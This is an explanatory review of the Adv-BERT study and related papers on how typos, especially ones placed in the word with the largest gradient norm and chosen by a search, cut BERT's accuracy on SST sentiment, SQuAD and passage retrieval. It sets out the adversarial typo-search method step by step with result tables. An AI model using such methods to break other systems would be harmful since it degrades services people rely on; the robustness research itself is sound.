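# Why typos in the most informative words hurt sentiment classifiers more than random typos

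## How BERT reads a sentence, and how a word's importance is scored

A sentiment classifier labels a piece of text as positive or negative, and one mistyped letter can make it give the wrong label. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020), in *Adv-BERT*, found that a typo in the word the classifier was most sensitive to reduced accuracy far more than a typo in a randomly chosen word. They found a smaller gap of the same kind in question answering. In one of their examples, a film critic complains that "a subject like this should inspire reaction in its audience" and that *The Pianist* does not. Their method picked out *inspire* and changed it to *inspird*.

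### The model and its two tasks

The classifier was a fine-tuned copy of BERT, a neural network that Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google introduced in *BERT* (2018). BERT turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each piece of the text. It first looks up each piece's starting vector, called an embedding, in a table and adds information about the piece's position. A stack of layers then recomputes every vector from all the others, both before and after it, so the vector for *good* changes when *not* comes before it. Sun and colleagues used the smaller of the two main sizes, which has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and about 110 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

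Devlin and colleagues pre-trained the network on about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the pieces at random and trained the network to predict the original pieces from the surrounding text. They hid most of the chosen pieces behind a mask but swapped a tenth of them for random other pieces. About 1.5% of all the pieces in pre-training were therefore deliberately wrong, but these errors were whole substituted pieces rather than typos.

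Fine-tuning comes after that. It starts from the pre-trained parameters, attaches a small output layer for the task at hand, and goes on training all the parameters on examples that people have labelled. For sentiment, the output layer takes the final vector of a special marker that stands in front of every input and turns it into two probabilities, one per label. With two labels and 768 numbers, that layer adds only 1,536 weights. Training lowers a quantity called the loss,

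$$\mathcal{L}(x, y) = -\log p(y \mid x),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label $y$ for the text $x$. The loss is about 0.1 when the model gives the correct label 90%, and about 2.3 when it gives it 10%.

The labelled reviews came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013) presented in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*. They took 11,855 sentences from film reviews on Rotten Tomatoes, used a parser to break them into 215,154 phrases, and had three people rate each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. The binary version drops the neutral sentences and labels the rest positive or negative, leaving 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing. Sun and colleagues reported their typo results on the 872 development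 sentences, so each sentence changes accuracy by a little over 0.1 percentage points. Random guessing would get about half of them right.

Two features of SST matter when judging how much depends on one word. Socher and colleagues found that most short phrases were neutral and that strong sentiment tended to build up in longer ones. Sun and colleagues followed the usual practice of training on the labelled phrases inside each training sentence as separate examples, so their classifier learned from fragments as well as whole sentences.

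The question-answering task was *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a set of 107,785 questions. Paid online workers read paragraphs from Wikipedia, wrote questions about them, and highlighted the answers in the text. Each answer is a span, a run of consecutive words from the passage. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the single word *gravity*, from a paragraph on meteorology. BERT receives the question and the passage as one sequence. Fine-tuning adds two vectors, one that scores each position as a possible start of the answer and one that scores each position as a possible end, and the system outputs the span with the highest combined score.

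SQuAD scores answers with two measures, both of which ignore punctuation and articles. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one of the reference answers. F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Rajpurkar and colleagues give *monsoon trough* and *movement of the monsoon trough* as an example of how two people's answers can differ. If the longer phrase is the reference and a system gives the shorter one, the exact match score is 0. Both of the system's words are in the reference, so precision is 1. They cover two of the reference's four words, not counting *the*, so recall is ½. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here is ⅔. If a question has several reference answers, the best score counts. A second human answerer reached 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the test set.

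### From words to pieces

BERT has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 pieces of text, which doesn't include most words, let alone most misspellings. Before the network processes a text, WordPiece cuts it into these pieces. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. WordPiece first splits the text into words at spaces and punctuation marks, then works through each word from the left, always taking the longest stretch of letters that is in the vocabulary.

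The correctly spelled word *robustness* is not in the vocabulary, so the program drops letters from the end until it reaches *robust*, which is in the vocabulary and becomes the first piece. The remainder, *ness*, matches the entry ##ness, where the hash signs mark a piece that occurs in the middle or at the end of a word. The result is [robust, ##ness]. Entries with and without the hash signs have separate embeddings, so BERT treats the same letters at the start of a word and further in as unrelated until training relates them. If the program reaches letters that it cannot match, it replaces the whole word with a special unknown token.

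The procedure is greedy and never goes back to check whether a shorter first piece would have divided the word more sensibly. It also doesn't account for similar spelling. One changed letter can move every boundary in the word, and *inspird* is split into three pieces unrelated to *inspire*.

### Scoring the importance of a word

To choose which words to misspell, Sun and colleagues needed an importance score for each word, which estimates how much the model's prediction on a text depends on that word. Words with high scores are called informative. Because the score is specific to the text and the model, the same word can be informative in one review and make no difference in another.

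Their score came from the gradient. Write $e_i$ for the embedding of the $i$-th piece of the text. The gradient of the loss at that embedding,

$$g_i = \nabla_{e_i}\,\mathcal{L}(x, y),$$

is a list of 768 numbers, one for each coordinate of $e_i$, and each gives the rate at which the loss changes as that coordinate increases. The gradient norm is the length of this list taken as a vector:

$$\lVert g_i \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{d=1}^{768} g_{i,d}^{\,2}}.$$

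Changing the embedding by a small vector $\delta$ changes the loss by roughly $g_i \cdot \delta$, which is at most $\lVert g_i \rVert \, \lVert \delta \rVert$. The gradient norm is therefore the largest increase in loss per unit length that a tiny change to the embedding can produce. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) presents the norm alongside a common alternative, which multiplies each coordinate of the gradient by the matching coordinate of the embedding, adds up the products and takes the absolute value.

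Derivative scores rely on a straight-line approximation of how the model's output changes with its word embeddings. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) scored words this way on SST. For "I hate the movie", all three networks they tried sensibly gave *hate* a high score. When they added "though the plot is interesting", the simplest network gave almost no score to the first clause but still labelled the sentence very negative. They concluded that first derivatives may be only a rough guide to what a word contributes. A typo probably strains the approximation further, because it replaces the word's pieces with different ones and so changes the embeddings by a large amount.

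Methods also differ in how they get from pieces back to words. Sun and colleagues chose the word containing the piece with the largest norm, while Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, averaged over all the pieces of a word. A long word with one very sensitive piece could therefore rank first under Sun's method but well down the list under averaging.

A blunter method is to take the word out and run the model again. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, scored a word $w$ by the drop in the probability of the label $Y$ when they deleted it from the text $X$:

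$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X \setminus w).$$

If deleting a word lowers the original label's probability from 0.95 to 0.60, the word's score is 0.35. If the deletion changes the predicted label, the score also includes the rise in the new label's probability. With only two labels, this doubles the score, so a fall from 0.95 to 0.30 gives 0.65 + 0.65 = 1.30, and words whose removal changes the label rank highest. Yoo and colleagues also tested replacing the word with the unknown token, which keeps the sentence the same length and is perhaps closer to what an unreadable typo does.

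Scoring words by removal needs only the model's outputs but takes one extra run per word. Gradients score every word in a single backward pass but require access to the model's internals.

A gradient norm is never negative, so it measures how sensitive the loss is to a word but not the direction of the word's effect, whereas a removal score can be positive or negative. Using a removal score based on log probability, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, found many words in SST whose removal improved the model's prediction. One was *revelatory*, which scored −0.90 in the negatively labeled sentence "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams". The *Pianist* review is somewhat similar, since *inspire* is an approving word in a disapproving sentence. Its large gradient norm shows that the loss was sensitive to the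 word, but not whether the word helped or hurt the classifier.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces a third approach, LIME. LIME repeatedly deletes random sets of words from a text and records the model's output each time. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. Each word's score is its coefficient in the linear model.

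### Typos, and the ways of choosing them

Most studies of typing errors work with four basic types, which *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) traces back to research from the 1990s. Applied to *inspire*, they look like this:

| Type | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | The typist hits a nearby key as well as the right one | inspirte |
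| Deletion | The typist leaves out a letter | inspre |
| Swap | Two neighbouring letters change places | insipre |
| Neighbouring key | The typist hits a nearby key in place of the right one | inspird |

Sun and colleagues used these four (calling the last one "mistype") and added errors based on sound, such as *agg* for *egg*, and substitutions from Wikipedia's list of common misspellings. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, would class the Wikipedia substitutions as hybrid, because an experimenter inserts recorded human errors into clean sentences. They reserve "natural" for misspellings that occur in real data and "synthetic" for those that an algorithm generates.

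A targeted typo goes into the word with the highest importance score, a random typo into a word picked by chance, and a least-informative typo into the word with the lowest score. Sun and colleagues call the targeted setting "max-grad" and the least-informative setting "min-grad". The typo budget, K, is the largest number of typos that one text may contain, so K = 0 is the clean text.

Their procedure for a targeted typo runs as follows:

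1. Compute the gradient norm for every piece of the text and find the word that contains the piece with the largest one.
2. Generate a list of misspellings of that word.
3. Run the classifier on the text with each misspelling in turn.
4. If any of them changes the predicted label, stop and count the attack as a success. Otherwise keep the most damaging misspelling and, if the budget allows, start again from step 1 with the damaged text.

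Steps 2 to 4 try out different typos, which a phrase like "one typo per sentence" can obscure. K limits how many typos the final text contains, but not how many the experimenter tries. Yoo and colleagues measure the amount of searching separately, by counting how many times the attack runs the model. A seven-letter word like *inspire* allows seven deletions and six swaps, not counting substitutions from neighbouring keys. An attacker also has more options against BERT than against older models that store whole words. As *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) points out, an attacker can do little to a word-level model except turn words into the unknown token, whereas with word pieces each added, dropped or swapped letter produces a different input. In its experiments, one swap of two letters, chosen to do harm, lowered a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy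 from 90.3% to 64.1%.

That figure describes a worst case, the damage when someone chooses the errors to hurt the model. The average case is the damage when errors fall by chance, which is closer to what a hurried typist produces. The two can differ widely for the same model. Suppose a sentence has twenty possible misspellings and exactly one of them flips the label. The classifier gets the sentence right 95% of the time if the misspelling is picked at random, but never if an attacker tries all twenty. A test can also pick the word at random and then search for its most harmful misspelling, which gives a result somewhere in between.

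## What targeted and random typos did to a sentiment classifier

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller uncased BERT, which converts all text to lower case, and it correctly labelled 92.9% of the 872 development sentences of SST. They then raised the typo budget K from 1 to 10 and compared targeted, random and least-informative typos. Since random draws differ from run to run, they repeated the random setting with five random seeds and gave the average and standard deviation. For the other two settings they gave one figure per budget.

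### How the program built a damaged sentence

The paper gives its search for damaging typos as a short program listing. To put a typo in the least informative word, the program picks the word with the smallest gradient norm instead of the largest, and the other steps are the same.

The typo generator produces the four basic types of error, the sound-based errors and the Wikipedia misspellings. An insertion can double a letter (*ooh!* for *oh!*) or add a space, and a neighbouring-key error can replace a letter with a digit (*0h*, with a zero, for *oh*).

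Sun and colleagues restricted the generator to plausible keyboard errors, so it did not draw replacement characters from the whole alphabet. They don't report how many misspellings it produced per word. Since a deletion removes "a random character", the list may have held only a few examples of each type of error.

The program stops as soon as a misspelling flips the label. Otherwise, it recomputes every gradient on the misspelled sentence, so the position of the second typo depends on the first.

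The listing has two apparent errors: it runs the classifier on the best sentence so far instead of the new candidate, and it never updates the highest score. Run as written, it would keep whichever misspelling came last on the list instead of the most harmful one. These are probably mistakes in the write-up, because the variables for the best sentence and the highest score would otherwise have no purpose. If the code had the same mistakes, the results would somewhat understate the damage at larger budgets. The effect at K = 1 would be slight, since the program would still test nearly every candidate, one step late.

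The listing covers only the largest and smallest gradient norms and has no line for the random setting. Sun and colleagues describe random words as a third target for the same typos, so the random setting probably changes only the choice of word and keeps the later steps, including the typo search. This is an inference from the listing, not something they state outright, but the accuracy figures are hard to explain any other way.

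If that reading is right, accuracy in all three settings is a worst-case figure over the misspellings that the program tries. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* gives a formula for this quantity:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\min_{s' \in A(s)} \mathbb{1}\left[C(s') = y\right]\right].$$

Here $A(s)$ is the set of damaged versions of the sentence $s$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[C(s') = y]$ is 1 if the classifier $C$ gives version $s'$ the correct label $y$ and 0 otherwise. The minimum is 0 if the classifier mislabels any version, and $\mathbb{E}_s$ averages over the sentences. Raising the budget $K$ adds versions to $A(s)$ without removing any, so accuracy can only fall or stay level.

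Sun and colleagues present their typos as natural mistakes that people make unintentionally. That fairly describes the form of each typo, but not how it was selected. They tried several typos on the classifier and kept the most damaging one, whereas accidental typos aren't selected this way.

### One typo

| Typo budget K | Targeted | Random (± standard deviation) | Least informative |
|---|---|---|---|
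| 0 | 92.9 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 86.1 ± 0.8 | 91.7 |
| 3 | 57.5 | 74.8 ± 1.1 | 89.0 |
| 5 | 53.6 | 60.8 ± 0.5 | 87.2 |
| 7 | 53.0 | 51.6 ± 0.5 | 84.9 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 39.3 ± 1.4 | 83.9 |

*Accuracy in % on the 872 development sentences of SST.*

One typo in the most informative word lowered the classifier's accuracy by 23.9 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for one in a random word and 1.2 for one in the least informative word. Those drops equal about 208, 59 and 10 of the 810 sentences the classifier had labelled correctly. The 17.1-point gap between targeted and random typos is more than twenty times the standard deviation across seeds, so the random choice of words can't explain it.

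The paper's text gives a different loss for the targeted typo, "22.6%". That figure matches a second table, where Sun and colleagues compare BERT with two older kinds of network. BERT's accuracy at K = 1 is 70.3% in that table, and 92.9 − 70.3 = 22.6. The two tables agree to the decimal for every K from 2 to 5. Separate runs would be unlikely to match so closely, so one of the K = 1 figures is more likely left over from an earlier draft. The two figures differ by about 11 sentences, and even with the higher accuracy, the gap to random typos would be 15.8 points.

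Sun and colleagues conclude that the gradient norm is a strong indicator of which words matter for the task. It clearly works better than random choice, but it looks weaker beside an exhaustive search. The attack in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* used no importance scores and tried every allowed edit in every eligible word until one flipped the label. One such edit per sentence lowered a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, compared with 69.0% under Sun's attack. The two classifiers were different, and the exhaustive attack tried more misspellings of each word as well as more words. Still, a difference that large suggests that in many sentences the word with the largest gradient norm was not the one where a typo could do the most harm.

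The least informative words were often very common ones, such as *the* and *it*. The classifier handled typos in these words well, even though the program searched for the most harmful misspelling of each.

### How much of the random damage came from the search

The 6.8-point loss from a random typo probably overestimates the harm from an accidental slip, because a search chose the misspelling, even though the word was random. For comparison, Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, fine-tuned BERT on 24,000 examples from SST-2, the binary version of SST, and tested it on sentences with 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% typos. They generated the typos once, without using the classifier, and gave the same misspelled sentences to every model in their study.

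Their typo generator, MULTYPO, comes from *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*. Its typo rate is the number of typos divided by the number of words. SST-2 sentences have 19.3 words on average, according to *VGCN-BERT* (2020), so the four rates come to roughly one, two, four and eight typos per sentence. That allows a rough comparison with Sun's random setting:

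| Typos per sentence | Points lost, random word with typo search (Sun) | Points lost, no typo search (Tang) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 12.3 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 25.8 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 45.8 | 18.8 |

The losses in the random setting are about two and a half to three times as large throughout, and a short search could produce that difference. In Tang and colleagues' test, one typo flipped about 2.6% of the sentences the classifier had labelled correctly. At that rate, three independent tries would flip 1 − 0.974³, or 7.6%, close to the 7.3% flipped in Sun's random setting at K = 1. Misspellings of one word are not independent, so the real search probably needed more than three tries.

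The two tests differ in more than the search. MULTYPO picks long words more often than short ones, never changes number words, and halves a word's chance of selection each time it adds a typo to that word. Its preference for long words should, if anything, have made its typos more harmful, because short words include most of the uninformative ones, such as *the* and *it*. But its typos closely imitate those of a ten-finger typist, and they hurt the large language models in the MULTYPO study less than typos that ignored the keyboard layout did. Sun's generator followed the keyboard layout too, but it also put digits inside words and used misspellings based on sound.

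*Noisy Text Data* (2020) argues, in response to Sun and colleagues, that errors in randomly chosen words are enough to cause a substantial drop, and an 18.8-point loss without any search supports that. At K = 1, both settings use a search, so the 17.1-point gap between them comes from the choice of word plus any effect the words have on the search itself.

### Why random typos overtook targeted ones

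Targeted typos lower accuracy more than random typos up to K = 6, where accuracy is 53.1% with targeted typos and 56.8% with random ones. With more typos, the random ones lower it more. At K = 7, accuracy is 51.6% with random typos and 53.0% with targeted ones, and by K = 10 it is 13.7 points lower with random typos.

The pattern is clearer as a rate. Dividing each drop in accuracy by the accuracy just before it gives the share of surviving sentences that the extra typo flipped. In the targeted setting the first typo flipped 26% of them, the second 10%, the third 8% and the fourth 6%. From the fifth typo on, the share was below 1%. In the random setting, each of the ten typos flipped between 6% and 10%. So most of the advantage of targeting came from the first typo, and after that the two settings were about equally effective for a while. (The sentences that survive a targeted typo are probably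 sturdier than the ones that survive a random typo, which makes the later rates look a little worse for targeting than they would on the same sentences.)

The decline to almost nothing occurs because the program in the listing can choose the same word again. After it turns *inspire* into *inspird*, the pieces of *inspird* may still have the largest gradient norm in the sentence, and then the next round goes back to that word. Sun and colleagues explain the plateau in this way, writing that the most informative words already contain typos by then and that further rounds no longer change any words in the sentence.

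The accuracy figures also fit the second half of that explanation. Accuracy in the targeted setting is 53.0% at K = 7, 8, 9 and 10. With 872 sentences, one more flipped label would have lowered it to 52.9%, so none of the 462 sentences still classified correctly at K = 7 flipped in the next three rounds. If the program had been adding second and third errors to the same words, a few labels would presumably have flipped by accident, so the text seems to have stopped changing.

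The random setting avoided this problem because it could always draw a new word. Ten draws from a 19-word sentence hit about eight different words on average, even if the program allows repeats. By K = 10, targeted typos had therefore damaged perhaps a handful of words in such a sentence, while random typos had damaged close to half. The least-informative setting also chose its words by gradient norm and may have got stuck in a similar way, since its extra loss shrank from 1.5 points at the sixth typo to 0.2 at the tenth. If so, its 9-point loss at K = 10 understates the harm of typos in ten different unimportant words.

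Later attack software usually prevents this. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) rebuilt 16 published attacks in one framework, and most of them forbid changing a word twice. One of these, DeepWordBug, edits characters, as Sun's method does. It ranks the words of a sentence by importance and works down the list. Against a BERT classifier on SST-2, it succeeded on 81.3% of sentences while altering 18.9% of the words on average, or three or four words in a sentence of typical length. Sun's targeted setting never flipped more than 43% of the sentences the classifier had got right. DeepWordBug isn't limited to plausible keyboard errors, so each of its typos probably did more damage, but moving on to the next word likely explains much of the difference.

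Sun and colleagues suggest that a deliberate attacker should mix targeted and random choices. Allowing only one typo per word would be a simpler fix. It would also have tested the importance score more cleanly, because the second typo would have gone to the second most informative word. The figures for K above about 4 are weak evidence about informative words, and the K = 1 row is the most reliable.

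### Why 50% is not the floor

Sun and colleagues say that accuracy in the targeted setting converges to almost chance level, which they put at around 50%. The two labels are nearly balanced in SST-2 as a whole, with 4,963 positive and 4,650 negative sentences according to *VGCN-BERT*, so a classifier that always answered "positive" would be right about 52% of the time. Accuracy plateaus at 53.0%, so the classifier does appear to be guessing.

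The random setting rules that reading out. Its accuracy passes 53% between K = 6 and K = 7 without slowing down and goes on to 39.3%. The exhaustive attack in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* went lower still, to 24.6% after two edits. (That paper, too, describes two edits per sentence as enough to bring a classifier down to random guessing, though BERT's score was half of what guessing would give.)

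The 53.0% accuracy in the targeted setting is close to chance only by coincidence. It is the accuracy that remained when the program ran out of new words to damage. Chance level, 50% here, is the accuracy of a classifier that answers each sentence once, with answers unrelated to the text. Under a search, the classifier answers many versions of each sentence, and one wrong answer counts as a failure. If it flipped a coin for each version and the program tried five, it would get all five right in one case out of 32, so its accuracy under attack would be about 3%. When someone chooses the typos to cause errors, accuracy can therefore fall below 50%, as far as zero.

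The 462 sentences that survived ten rounds of the targeted setting kept their correct labels through every misspelling the program tried in its chosen words, so the classifier was still using something in their text that indicated the right answer. A classifier that guessed at random would have lost nearly all the sentences in the first round.

### Which types of typo did the most harm

Sun and colleagues also ran the attack with each type of typo separately, counting sound-based errors and Wikipedia misspellings as one type, and once with all types together. Neighbouring-key errors hurt the classifier most and insertions least.

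Their explanation is based on how the tokenizer splits words. An insertion such as *applee* for *apple* may hardly change the pieces, while a neighbouring-key error can turn *own* into *0wn* or *9wn*, strings that appeared rarely, if at all, in BERT's training data. This is plausible because WordPiece matches from the left, so an extra letter at the end leaves the beginning intact. Sun's example *robustnesss* becomes [robust, ##ness, ##s], which is the correct split plus one extra piece. When a digit replaces the first letter, the tokenizer can't start with any piece that begins with the correct letter.

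The order is different in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, where insertions were the most harmful type and swaps the mildest. One edit of a given type left BERT's accuracy at these levels:

| Type of edit | Accuracy after one edit (%) | Accuracy after two edits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 46.2 | 26.4 |
| Neighbouring key | 54.3 | 34.9 |
| Deletion | 59.2 | 39.9 |
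| Swap | 64.1 | 47.4 |

That paper's explanation is that some types of edit gave the attack more misspellings to try. The attack tried every allowed edit between a word's first and last letters. In a seven-letter word such as *inspire*, this gives four swaps and five deletions. Replacing each inner letter with its neighbours on the keyboard gives around 20 more candidates, and inserting any letter of the alphabet into any of the six gaps gives roughly 150. The types of edit with more candidates did more harm, in exactly this order. Insertions had the most chances to include a damaging misspelling, regardless of how much harm a typical insertion does.

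Sun's experiment probably allowed far fewer insertions. All three examples in the paper (*ooh!*, *applee* and *robustnesss*) repeat a letter already in the word, and the keyboard restriction would have excluded most of the alphabet. The two results are therefore compatible, because doubling a letter is a mild error for BERT, while inserting arbitrary letters gives a search many chances to find a harmful one. Neighbouring-key errors may have ranked top in Sun's experiment partly for the same reason, since a word usually has more of them than it has deletions or swaps. Sun and colleagues didn't equalise the number of candidates per type, so their ranking reflects both the harm of a typical error and the number of errors the search could choose from.

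## What a single typo did to question answering

Sun and colleagues repeated their experiment on SQuAD, where BERT has to find the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. They fine-tuned the same smaller model, left the passages intact and put one typo in each question. One typo did so much damage that they didn't test more typos per question.

| Place of the typo | Exact match | Points lost | F1 | Points lost |
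|---|---|---|---|---|
| No typo | 80.4 | – | 88.2 | – |
| Least informative word | 41.8 | 38.6 | 67.6 | 20.6 |
| Random word | 35.6 | 44.8 | 60.5 | 27.7 |
| Most informative word | 23.6 | 56.8 | 45.9 | 42.3 |

*BERT's scores in % on SQuAD v1.1, with at most one typo per question.*

Targeted typos again did the most damage and typos in the least informative word the least, but the relative differences were much smaller than in sentiment classification. One targeted typo reduced the sentiment classifier's accuracy about 3.5 times as much as a random one. In question answering, it reduced exact match only 1.3 times as much and F1 1.5 times as much. A typo in the least informative word had almost no effect on sentiment accuracy, but in question answering it reduced exact match two thirds as much as a targeted typo did, and F1 half as much.

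This is partly because random typos had already removed 44.8 of the 80.4 points, so no way of choosing the word could have removed more than 1.8 times as many. Targeted typos still lowered exact match by 12.0 points more than random ones did, and F1 by 14.6 points more, not far below the 17.1-point gap in sentiment. Choosing words by gradient norm therefore still made a large difference, but the bigger change from sentiment is that a typo anywhere in the question did great harm.

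Sun and colleagues gave no standard deviation for the random setting this time. But SQuAD's development set has roughly 10,000 questions, so sampling error should be about half a point, too small to change the order of the three settings.

### Why a question is more fragile than a review

Sun and colleagues concluded that the question-answering system was much more brittle than the sentiment classifier, and that robustness therefore depends on the task. They didn't explain the difference, so the explanations below are inferences, some supported by indirect evidence.

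The shorter length of questions can't account for most of the gap. Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, put the average SQuAD question at 10 words, about half the length of an SST-2 sentence, so one typo affects twice as large a share of the text. But two random typos in a review affect about the same share as one in a question, and they lowered the score by only 12.3 points.

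The words also do a different job. A reviewer often signals an opinion several times, while a question tends to name the thing it asks about once. BERT has to connect that name to the passage, and a misspelling can break the connection. Sen and Saffari found something consistent with this when they trained BERT on five question-answering datasets and compared the five resulting models. The more of an answerable question's words also occurred in the passage, the more of the models got it right. They also cut off the second half of each SQuAD question, and F1 fell from 75.6 to 36.4. (They used SQuAD 2.0, a later version that adds unanswerable questions.)

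The model doesn't necessarily need every word. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) deleted the least important words of SQuAD questions one at a time, as long as an older system called DrQA kept giving exactly the same answer. The questions shrank to 2.3 words on average. When "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", DrQA still found the right answer, with more confidence than before.

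These results conflict less than they seem to, because Feng and colleagues searched for deletions that left the answer unchanged, while Sun and colleagues searched for misspellings that changed it. A single question can easily have both kinds of edit. Feng and colleagues also give a reason to be careful with low importance scores. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", their gradient-based score ranked *Broncos* lowest, although the passage described where two different teams practised. Sun and colleagues used a different score and model, but if their gradient norms also ranked important words too low, some of their "least informative" typos landed in words that define the question.

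The form of the answer probably matters most. A typo makes a sentiment classifier fail only if it flips the label, whereas in SQuAD the answer only has to gain or lose one word at either end. Sen and Saffari give the average passage length as 120 words, which allows 120 × 121 / 2 = 7,260 possible spans, only a few of which match a reference answer.

The F1 scores support this. On clean questions F1 was 7.8 points above exact match, but with a random typo it was 24.9 points above, so many of the new wrong answers still overlapped the right one. A rough estimate is possible if one assumes that only the questions that stopped matching lost any credit. With a typo in the least informative word, 38.6 points of lost exact match cost 20.6 points of F1, so those answers kept an average F1 of

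$$1 - \frac{20.6}{38.6} \approx 0.47.$$

The same calculation gives 0.38 for random typos and 0.26 for targeted ones. Typos in unimportant words often seem to have changed where the answer started or ended, while targeted typos more often made the model choose a different part of the passage. F1 is therefore more useful than exact match for comparing words, since exact match counts both kinds of failure alike.

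The typo search may have increased the number of near misses. Sun and colleagues don't say what counts as a changed prediction when the answer is a span. If a shift of one word was enough, the search often stopped before reaching a misspelling that would have produced a completely wrong answer. The F1 losses would then understate the damage one typo could do.

### Questions that people retyped

Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseQA*, measured how ordinary typing errors affect question answering. Three people retyped 1,190 questions from SQuAD's development set. They could see the original question but not their own typing, so they couldn't correct their mistakes. Of the retyped questions, 51.6% differed from the original by at least one character, and a quarter by two or more.

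BERT's exact match fell from 72.8% to 69.2% on these questions, and its F1 from 84.7 to 81.8. (The paper's text gives the F1 drop as 2.4, but the scores in its table differ by 2.8.) Ravichander and colleagues also made an artificial version in which each word had a 25% chance of getting a wrong letter from a neighbouring key. Both scores fell by about 11 points on that version, which they attributed to the larger number of damaged words.

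Sun's random typos lowered exact match by 44.8 points, more than twelve times the loss from retyping. Part of the difference arises because the typists copied some questions perfectly. BERT gives the same answer to an identical question, so the whole loss from retyping came from the 51.6% of questions that changed. On those questions, exact match fell by about 7.0 points and F1 by about 5.5. Sun's random typos still caused a loss five to six times as large, although half of the changed questions had more than one wrong character.

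The typo search could explain most of what remains. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, swapped two neighbouring letters in SQuAD questions without any search, and the answer of a larger BERT changed in 11.6% of cases. In one example, *duty* became *udty* and the answer went from 7 million to 5 million. Sun's random typos destroyed 55.7% of the exact matches. By the same reckoning as for sentiment, seven independent tries at 11.6% each would change

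$$1 - 0.884^7 \approx 58\%$$

of the answers. Sun's generator used six sources of typos, so seven or more candidates per word is plausible, though the real search would again have needed somewhat more.

When Ribeiro and colleagues ran the same kind of test on a BERT sentiment classifier with tweets about airlines, 5.2% of its predictions changed. By that measure, question answering is about twice as fragile as sentiment analysis. In Sun's random setting, question answering lost nearly eight times as large a share of its correct outputs (55.7% against 7.3%). The models and texts differed, but question answering does seem to be more fragile, and the search seems to have exaggerated the difference.

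The kinds of error differed too. One retyped question begins with *WHat*, an error that disappears when a model converts its input to lower case. Sun's typos included more severe ones, such as digits inside words. Edits that barely change the wording can also disrupt a model that answers by choosing a span. When Ravichander and colleagues deleted the final question mark, F1 fell by about 5 points, more than it fell after retyping.

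In another test, they put neighbouring-key errors in every noun and adjective of the questions, without searching for harmful ones, and BERT lost 11.7 points of F1. Sun's study did search for harmful typos, and its model lost 20.6 points from one typo in the least informative word. The two studies used different copies of BERT and different typo generators, but it's hard to explain the larger drop from a single typo without the search.

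### Which words matter when nobody searches

Ravichander and colleagues ran that test to find out whether the location of an error matters. Errors in all the function words, such as pronouns, conjunctions and articles, lowered F1 by 6.7 points, a little over half the drop caused by errors in the nouns and adjectives. The researchers chose the words by part of speech, not by an importance score, and the two groups didn't necessarily contain the same number of words, so this test is only loosely comparable with Sun's settings. Deleting the words lowered F1 far more than misspelling them did, to 67.8 without the function words and 66.0 without the nouns and adjectives, so BERT was evidently still getting some information from the misspelled words.

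Search is an even harder version of the problem, because queries are shorter and the right passage is one among millions. Zhuang and Zuccon (2021), in *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*, used MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages and real queries from Bing. They put one typo in a random word of each query, which had about six keywords, without searching for the most damaging one. They tested a dense retriever, which uses BERT to turn queries and passages into vectors and ranks passages by how similar their vectors are to the query's. They measured MRR@10, which gives a query 1 point if the first relevant passage is ranked first, ½ if it is second, and so on down to tenth place, then averages over all queries.

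The retriever's MRR@10 fell from 0.296 to 0.141, a loss of 52%. So one typo can do great damage to a short text even without a search for harmful misspellings. Which word had the typo still mattered. Zhuang and Zuccon found that the queries with the largest losses often had the typo in a keyword essential to the query's meaning. About 300 of the 6,980 queries did better with a typo, usually one in an unimportant word such as a stopword (a very common word like *the* or *of*).

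Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022) tested that observation in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*. They trained a similar retriever and put typos in the test questions, either in any word, only in words that aren't stopwords, or only in phrases that the question shares with the relevant passage. The shared phrases were typically names, such as "president of the united states". They used MS MARCO and Natural Questions, a set of Google queries with answers in Wikipedia. For Natural Questions, they measured how often one of the top five passages contained the answer.

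| Test | No typos | Typos in any word | Typos in shared phrases | Loss in shared phrases ÷ loss in any word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, answer in top five (%) | 67.3 | 49.5 | 38.9 | 1.6 |
| MS MARCO, MRR@10 (× 100) | 28.1 | 15.1 | 10.5 | 1.4 |

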